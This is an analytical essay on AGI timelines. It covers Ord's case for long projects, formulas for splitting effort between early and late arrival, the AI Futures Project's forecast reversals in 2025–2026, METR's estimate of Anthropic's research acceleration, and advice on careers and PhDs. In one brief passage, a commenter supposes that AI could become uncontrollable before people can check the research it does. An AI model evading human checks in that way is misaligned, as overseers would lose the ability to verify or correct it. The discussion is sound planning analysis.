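A 20% loss matters only if the alternatives are nearly as good, and Ord thinks long projects often do several times as much good as short ones. A project with ten times the impact of the best short one would still have eight times its impact after the loss. Ord founded Giving What We Can with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, he had to ask Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and hundreds of people now work in that field.

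All of these examples succeeded, though. If only one long project in ten achieves a tenfold gain and the rest achieve nothing, the average long project is no better than the short one, even before the deduction. Ord's examples show that large gains are possible, but someone choosing a project also needs to know how often similar projects fail.

The 80% also depends on Ord's forecast. The forecaster in the worked example, with a median of five years, would expect the book to keep half its value. Lengthening the median to eight years raises that to between 62% and 87%, depending on the method, with the fixed delay giving the highest figure.

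Ord's calculation treats the benefit as arriving all at once in year 5. Books and organisations often produce benefits over many years, and AGI could cut those benefits short. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived falls from 80% at year 5 to 50% at year 12. If the benefits came evenly over those seven years, the project would keep roughly 65% of its value.

### What a small field changes

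Ord himself says the chance of being too late is only part of the calculation. Like Greenblatt, he thinks direct work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now, while few people do it. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Ord explains the reasoning in a postscript to his 2014 essay and credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt. The earlier AGI comes, the less work the field will have done by then, and the more each extra year of work will add.

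Suppose the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total the field has done when AGI arrives. Say that this total is 1,000 person-years if AGI comes within five years and 5,000 if it comes later, and that early arrival has a 20% chance. Work that is useful straight away counts in both cases, while work that takes five years counts only in the late one:

useful now: 0.2 ÷ 1,000 + 0.8 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00036

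useful after five years: 0.8 ÷ 5,000 = 0.00016

The immediate work is worth 2.25 times as much. If Ord's book were competing with it, the book would have to do more than 2.25 times as much good when it came out in time, compared with 1.25 times in the simple calculation. Early arrival has only a 20% chance here but provides more than half the value of working now.

A tenfold gain would still easily meet this threshold, but a twofold gain would not. Ord allows for cases like these, guessing that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should stick with it about half the time after considering AI timelines.

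### Dividing the work

Spreading effort across early and late arrival makes sense if returns diminish, so that the tenth team working on early arrival adds less than the first team preparing for late arrival. Uncertainty about the date is not enough to justify it. A gambler who is unsure which bet will win, but cares only about average winnings and can bet any amount at fixed odds, should still put everything on the best bet.

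Assume that every doubling of effort on one case adds the same amount of good, and that work on one case is useless in the other. If p is the chance of early arrival and L is how many times more good a doubling does in the early case, the best share of effort for early arrival is

pL ÷ (pL + 1 − p).

The table applies this to the worked example.

| Forecast | Chance within 3 years | Share for early arrival if L = 1 | Share if L = 3 |
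|---|---|---|---|
| Original, median 5 years | 26% | 26% | 51% |
| Slow scenario added, median 8 years | 18% | 18% | 40% |
| Every duration multiplied by 1.6, median 8 years | 11% | 11% | 27% |
| Every date delayed by 3 years, median 8 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When L is 1, the shares of effort match the probabilities. Ord's advice to hedge towards early arrival means using a higher L. At Greenblatt's 25% chance within two and a half years, more than half the effort should go to early arrival if L is above 3. At the 10% that Ord gives to the next three years, L would have to be above 9. Ord and Greenblatt use different milestones, and Greenblatt also expects early work to carry over to late arrival, which this formula ignores. Even so, much of their disagreement is about the values of p and L, and Forethought, in its note on leverage, questions whether L is above 1.

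A field can spread its effort without every member dividing their time. For example, a researcher might be able to produce 10 units of useful work for early arrival or 4 for late arrival, and a junior official 1 or 10. If both divide their time equally, together they produce 5.5 units for early arrival and 7 for late. If the researcher works only on early arrival and the official only on late, they produce 10 units for each.

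When Wiblin read him Greenblatt's reply in the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord agreed with nearly all of it and said he had perhaps focused too much on the risk of finishing late. But he thought Greenblatt's reasons apply to some people much more than others. A theorist working on AI safety may well do better with a near deadline. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 should probably keep going. On Ord's forecast, there is roughly a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, so the plan has about a 30% chance of working in time. That could be worth it for an influential post, but the 40% discount for the risk of being too late is much larger than the 20% for a book.

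Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises the advice as specialisation across a portfolio. Somebody should work on each plausible period, but individuals need not hedge against all of them. Those who specialise will sometimes prepare for the wrong period. An author whose book is at the printer when transformative AI arrives will feel foolish, even though the decision to write it may have been sound at the time. Ord thinks people avoid long projects partly because they dread this feeling.

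Specialisation can fail if everyone hears the same advice. Ord was frustrated by people who say that nobody should do work that takes more than a year to produce results. Wiblin had not heard anyone go that far, though Jurkovic's advice to most nontechnical people in AI safety comes close. Ord conceded that such statements might do some good if too many people are working on slow projects and only a few of them follow the advice.

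The same uncertainty affects Ord's advice, because whether the field needs more slow work depends on how much it already has. He suggested that someone list what people would wish they had started if they turned out to have 10 or 15 years. Wiblin proposed a research institute on what governments should do when there is no work left for people. Such an institute might take three years to build into a meaningful organisation.

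## How published forecasts moved between 2025 and late 2026

The AI Futures Project's frequent, dated forecasts show what happened after its members lengthened their medians during 2025. The members moved their dates earlier three times in 2026, and by November all of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

### Later medians in 2025

The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past medians for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI.

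| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July – August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a forecast that gives only a year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. Because a year had passed, the wait he expected grew by less, from two and a half years to five. Lifland's median moved two and a half years later over the same period, or three and a half years later counting from April 2025.

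Before that, both men had been shortening their forecasts for years. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety lean towards short timelines, and he corrected for that. Over the next three years, he moved his median 28 years earlier.

Forecasts lengthened in 2025 largely because of modelling. In February, Kokotajlo accepted an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about how much work would remain after AI had mastered the existing benchmarks. He said a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably made him more willing to believe it. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting errors in the April 2025 model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 because of early results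 from the project's next model, the AI Futures Model.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told a newspaper that many other people had also moved their timelines later during the year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

### How newspapers reported the delay

Murray's remark appeared in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which had almost the same headline as a Guardian story. The Examiner article reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that he and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". A reader would infer a delay of perhaps four or five years.

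The 2027 figure was the group's mode, not its median. The AI Futures Project's website displayed the model's output with Lifland's parameters by default. The project found that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had also presented this output as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029.

Comparing Lifland with Lifland gives a much smaller change. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In January 2026, his median for AC was early 2032, about a year and a half later. (AC is slightly less demanding, so this understates the delay a little.)

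The Irish Examiner gave careful readers the information they needed, describing 2027 as a "most likely" guess and quoting Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". But it gave no probability of early arrival. That month, Kokotajlo still forecast a 28% chance that AGI would arrive before the next US president took office in January 2029.

Ten months later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". The first headline was about the middle of a forecast and the second was about the early end, so the difference between them doesn't show a complete reversal. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already given AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so a newspaper could have truthfully reported then that AGI might arrive as soon as next year.

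### Progress measured against AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, compared its dated predictions with actual progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated the pace of progress on each quantity the scenario had predicted, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but this was considered the worse indicator.

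The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

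Progress in the length of software tasks that AI could complete was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the April 2025 model. It was only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

Full automation of coding would arrive in late 2027 even at 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this estimate to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, but that was still earlier than either man's median at the time.

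By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the project put it at 70% to 90%.

### Earlier medians in April and August 2026

The first reversal came three months after the newspaper stories about a delay.

| Median for AC | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

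In April, the AI Futures Project also moved its TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than expected over the previous three to five months. METR's revised measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

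Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought AI would need to handle to reach AC. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year after seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed. This removes 1.6 doublings in task length, which at four months each would bring AC forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added a way of forecasting AC that does not depend on task length. They start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

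log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to 3.6 months, which would bring AC forward to November 2027. Kokotajlo used 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

The starting value matters even more. An earlier METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. With a five-month doubling time, AC arrives in spring 2030 if the starting value is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

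The project found it encouraging that task length, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was back in 2027, the year newspapers had reported he had abandoned.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Other researchers had been looking for signs of acceleration since the spring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be starting to pull ahead but considered it "too early to tell". Anthropic's Mythos model was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in the computing power used to train it might explain the jump.

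Testing that explanation required data from inside the company. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an eleven-week investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

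The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

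The result depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

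METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which was Todd's main alternative explanation. METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Readers cannot check most of these findings because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details about bottlenecks, to avoid helping competitors.

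Outsiders had little chance of seeing the acceleration earlier. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Only the unreleased models rule that out. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

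### What a doubling requires

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers.

AI capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all of the acceleration. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If it supplied two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

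Software research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software improvement grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9, or 4 to 9 times as much.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimated a factor of about 10, though she called this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about 12.

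These numbers are surprising given what one sceptic had expected. In late 2025, Greenblatt sketched for Redwood Research what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 to come true. Research engineers would have to work about five times as fast by September 2026. Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance and expected a speed-up of about two times by early 2027. Cotra's estimate makes 6% look low, but it does not show that events are following the sketch, because it covers all research labour, not just engineering, and is inferred from benchmark scores.

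### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. They wanted to release it quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. All of them now expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

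They cited METR's report as the largest single influence. They read it as implying that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. A rough calculation gives the same figure: if progress is running 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, AI's help with research had been one of the measures that were behind the scenario.

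The project's model also failed to predict this result. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. How badly the model failed depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, the low figure that would not surprise METR, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

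The project tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
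| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks, extended | late 2027 |
| Speed-up reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The project produced it by keeping only the simulations that agreed with METR's estimate, a small share that had predicted unusually fast progress. If the model was wrong about November, those simulations may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons. The date also moved later when the project required the simulations to match a much smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's errors but reached no strong conclusions.

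The simpler methods do not depend on the model being right, and most of them still give 2027. But they are not independent of each other, because all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so a mistake about Anthropic could affect the whole table. Some also leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

Forecasters outside the project also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a "strong update" towards shorter timelines because AI was speeding up research more than he had realised and was improving faster. He made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, since that depends on whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Mowshowitz reports that Patel, whose median for AI that learns on the job had been 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

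Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but kept his probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

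### How other forecasters did

Other forecasters also underestimated recent progress, as the AI Futures Project did. In October 2026, before METR's report, Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened.

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
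| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

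The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had also been far too cautious about mathematics, giving AI only a 7% chance of achieving such a result by the end of 2027.

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between it and the older, slower trend. Many people adjust AGI timelines in a similar way. The faster trend continued, which is one reason the forecasts were too low.

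The other reason was that Todd had treated exponential growth as linear. If a benchmark score is growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Forecasters in a separate survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

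Company leaders made the opposite mistake, predicting progress too early. Greenblatt wrote in an essay for Redwood Research that Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, and concluded that this did not happen on time. Amodei and Anthropic's larger prediction, AGI by early 2027, is still open. Greenblatt proposed counting it as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work or most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

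*AI 2027* did comparatively well because it predicted such rapid progress. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though its overall pace was somewhat too fast.

Benchmarks and revenue don't directly measure progress toward AGI, though, and METR's acceleration estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Neither that estimate nor Todd's scoring therefore shows how long AI will take to master work whose results are hard to check.

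### The chance of early arrival in the same forecasts

In January 2025, Kokotajlo's median of 2027 implied at least a 50% chance of AGI within three years. A year later, his forecast gave about a 28% chance of AGI within the next three years. Lengthening his median had roughly halved the chance of early arrival, but that chance was still substantial.

His median forecast had moved to 2030, but by November he and his colleagues gave the same milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving within about fourteen months. The later median was a poor guide to near-term risk, and someone who heard only that figure could easily have concluded that preparations for the next three years could wait.

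The November figures are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, although the project was urging companies to slow down. The January figures were predictions of what would actually happen. This difference may explain some of the rise, but it cannot explain all of it, because the project attributes much of the change to new evidence about how fast AI research was moving.

The reversal does not prove that the 2025 lengthening was a mistake. Nobody has built an SAR, and forecasts could move later again if METR's estimate is too high or automation runs into a bottleneck. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later in one year, then most of the way back in ten months. Swings of that size support Ord's case for wide distributions. Mowshowitz would find it surprising, but not shocking, if nothing close to an SAR existed at the end of 2028 even though nobody had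 slowed development.

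## Research, careers and funding: which plans change when the median moves

The forecaster in the worked example lengthened their median from five years to eight. That change nearly doubles the value of some plans and makes no difference to others. Three rules distinguish the two kinds, and they apply to most decisions about research, training and money.

### Three rules

Some plans are useful only if they finish before AGI arrives. Such a plan keeps its value multiplied by the chance that AGI comes after the plan's lead time, as in Ord's example of the book. For a plan that takes eight years, the forecaster's original figure is

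1 − Φ( ln(8 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.8 ) ≈ 28%.

After the correction, an eight-year plan has a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, whichever method the forecaster used, because eight years is now the median. That makes the plan 1.8 times as valuable as before. A three-year plan's chance starts at 74% and ends between 73% and 100%, so its value rises by about a third at most and may not rise at all.

Other plans work like insurance and pay off only if AGI comes early. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and averts a loss of 20 if AGI arrives within three years. With p as the chance of that, the safeguard is worth buying if

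20 × p > 1, which means p > 5%.

The forecaster began with a 26% chance of early arrival, and four of the five corrections leave it at 11% or more. Only the fixed delay lowers the chance too far for the safeguard to be worth buying. The choice of correction matters more for a weaker safeguard. If the safeguard averted a loss of 7, the chance would have to be at least about 14% to justify buying it, so it would also not be worth buying for a forecaster who multiplied every duration by 1.6.

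Sometimes the question is when to be ready. Being ready early wastes money on something nobody needs yet, and being late does harm. Suppose each year of lateness costs nine times as much as each year of earliness, and let F be the chance that AGI has arrived by the planned date. Postponing the date slightly saves 1 per year of postponement if AGI has not arrived and costs 9 if it has. Postponing therefore pays as long as

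1 × (1 − F) > 9 × F, which means F < 10%.

The best date is the 10th percentile of the forecast. If being late were as bad as being early, the best date would be the median.

| Correction | Value an 8-year plan keeps | Value a 3-year plan keeps | Net gain from the safeguard | Best date if lateness costs 9 times as much | Best date if costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 74% | 4.2 | 1.8 years | 5 years |
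| Delay every date by 3 years | 50% | 100% | −1 | 4.8 years | 8 years |
| Multiply every duration by 1.6 | 50% | 89% | 1.2 | 2.9 years | 8 years |
| Add a slow scenario | 50% | 82% | 2.6 | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| Keep years 0–3, spread out the next years | 50% | 74% | 4.2 | 1.8 years | 8 years |
| Widen both sides | 50% | 73% | 4.4 | 1.0 years | 8 years |

Work has to begin one lead time before it is needed, so a training programme that takes four years to produce its first researchers has to start four years ahead. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the forecaster wants those researchers in 1.8 years. That is already impossible, so the programme should start at once. It should still start at once after every correction except the fixed delay, which allows a wait of about ten months. If being late and being early are equally bad, the starting date moves from one year away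 to four, whichever correction the forecaster made.

### Safety techniques and foundational research

A later median has little effect on work that developers can apply to today's models, such as better monitoring of AI agents. A one-year project of this kind has a 98% chance of finishing in time under the original forecast, and a 90% to 100% chance after the median moves later. Forethought judges that detailed plans using techniques that are ready now are most valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027.

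Such work risks going out of date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that 1% to 30% of the language model research at the time would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. In their main estimates, research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence over AI developers, through personal contacts or policy, loses about 22% a year, because other companies may take the lead.

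At those rates, research done today keeps 86% of its value after five years and 79% after eight, while influence keeps 29% and 14%. A later median is therefore a modest reason to postpone research on current models and a stronger reason to postpone buying influence over today's leading companies.

Foundational research is the plan that gains most clearly from a later median. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, may take many years to become useful for making AI systems safer. An eight-year research programme that looked barely worth starting under a five-year median becomes 1.8 times as attractive under the later one.

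Much of the older advice on timing assumed far more time than either median implies. In 2014, Ord wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that most of the risk from AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on working out which problems matter most, improving skills and organisations, and attracting more people and money. He thought most research on specific risks could wait, except early work that would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect.

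Moving a median from five years to eight does not make that advice apply again, because eight years is still less than the decade Ord set aside for preparation. It does leave more time for research that has to be done in stages. Ord was least certain about this part of his argument, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

### Could AI systems finish the research?

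*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay from April 2025, disputes the assumption made so far that research is worthless if AGI arrives before the researchers finish. It argues that capable AI systems could continue work that people had only begun, and that even a very incomplete research agenda would help people direct them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The essay makes this case mainly for theoretical subjects such as agent foundations and decision theory, which might take people decades to make practical without AI help.

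If unfinished work keeps a share s of its value when AGI comes first, then

value kept = P(T > lead time) + s × P(T ≤ lead time).

For an eight-year programme this gives:

| Share kept if AGI comes first | Median 5 years | Median 8 years | Gain from the later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 35% | 55% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 64% | 75% | 1.2 times |

The better AI is at continuing long research, the less the median matters. One commenter on the essay thought that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. In that case, the research would keep only about 10% of its value if AGI arrived early, so the median would still matter.

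Whether AI systems would take up the research depends partly on who controls them. Another commenter expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, so an agenda they did not respect would make no progress. Someone else replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models, since only one leading company needs to sell access. The objection was that once AI can automate research, companies will want most of their computing power for their own, and may stop selling their best models. If progress speeds up, a model only 90 days behind could be far less capable. METR's investigation partly supports that worry, because the clearest evidence of Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released.

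Trust is a harder problem. People want the research because they don't yet know how to make powerful AI reliable, but the plan depends on powerful AI to complete it. That could work if there is a period when AI can do the research and people can still check the results. It fails if AI becomes uncontrollable first. The commenter who put the loss at a factor of ten also pointed out that distant theory takes time away from policy and monitoring current systems, and that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction.

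The argument is more convincing for research whose results are easy to check, where AI already does much better than on open-ended questions. Someone who hopes AI will continue their work has good reason to focus on stating the problem precisely and finding a way to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. They can leave laborious engineering until AI makes it easy. Slow data collection should start now, as one commenter argued about research on ageing, because AI cannot go back and take missed measurements.

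### Doctorates and career changes

A doctorate in AI can take six years, long enough for AGI to arrive before the student graduates. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, worked through the calculation while advising people on careers at 80,000 Hours. The forecasting site Metaculus then had a median of July 2027 for AGI, but it also gave a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029, about six years away. Leaving out the 9% chance that AGI by the site's definition already existed, a career that started six years later would keep

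41 ÷ 91 ≈ 45%

of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

The forecaster in the worked example would start from nearly the same position, with a 41% chance that AGI takes more than six years. To justify the delay, the doctorate would have to make the student about 2.4 times as effective. After the median moves to eight years, the chance rises to 57–74%, and the doctorate would have to make the student only 1.4 to 1.8 times as effective.

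Lawsen thinks the student's suitability for a particular doctorate usually matters more than this. Some students would flourish under a good supervisor and others would be miserable, and some careers are nearly closed to people without the degree. Students also do research during a doctorate, so it is not simply a six-year delay. Lawsen mentions one who, in the second year, published an alignment paper that looks influential. But academics find it harder than company researchers to work on the most advanced models, which matters most if AGI comes soon.

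Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied under Lawsen's essay that the calculation understates the urgency, because a year of work counts the same in it whenever the work happens. The AI safety field was growing by perhaps 40% a year, and early work helps it grow. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people cannot do in one year what 10 people can do in ten. Todd estimated that an extra year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as an extra year a decade from now.

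Lawsen answered that some effects support the opposite conclusion. Work done just before AGI benefits from a much clearer view of what AGI will look like, and experienced researchers achieve more when they have junior colleagues to direct. Graduate school also replaces a person's least experienced working years.

Todd thought that a change in the median from 25 years to 20 would barely affect how much time people should spend building skills, but that a change in the chance of AGI within ten years could affect it a lot. With a one-third chance each of short, medium and long timelines, Todd thought it might be best for about 70% of people's effort to go to the short case. In the earlier formula for dividing effort, a 70% share corresponds to early work doing about 4.7 times as much good as late work.

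Cook, commenting on the same essay, thought timelines had shortened enough that fewer people should start doctorates, and suggested raising the standard of personal fit. By the same reasoning, a forecaster whose median moves from five to eight years can lower that standard somewhat. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training people to lead research, though most jobs in the field don't need a doctorate. A later median therefore strengthens the case for a doctorate much more for someone who wants to lead research than for someone who wants to be a research engineer.

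Mid-career moves are usually quicker. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), Todd says people can move into AI safety jobs in operations, communications or policy within a few months, without a technical background. A move that takes less than a year loses almost nothing under any of the worked forecasts. There is also work available. Todd says METR has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter. At that rate, the current list would take four to eight years to complete.

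The speed of forecast revisions is another reason not to base career plans on the median. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (April 2025) encouraged readers to consider work that produces results sooner. Experts' forecasts then lengthened and, as Wiblin describes, shortened again within months. Someone who enrolled in a doctorate because of the later medians of January 2026 would have seen most of that lengthening reversed before finishing the first year. However, Lawsen notes that dropping out of a doctorate is easier than getting into one, so a student who enrols and watches the evidence keeps more options than one would expect from the six-year figure.

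### Direct research or training more researchers

An experienced researcher can spend the next year doing safety research or training people who will do it later. Training can multiply the researcher's effort. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. But the trainees have to be ready in time, and if AGI arrives early, its safety will depend on people who already have the skills.

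Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two models of this choice. One counts only the direct effect of research. It compares a case in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with a case in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. As in the earlier example of a small field, an extra year of work is worth less in proportion to the total that people will do before AI arrives. Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the odds of early arrival, and five estimated each of the other quantities. The median estimates gave

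0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

The 0.22 is the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival. The 1.5 is included because researchers can aim their work better at a nearby problem, and the 10 because the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so research for the early case was about three times as valuable, even though late arrival was much more likely.

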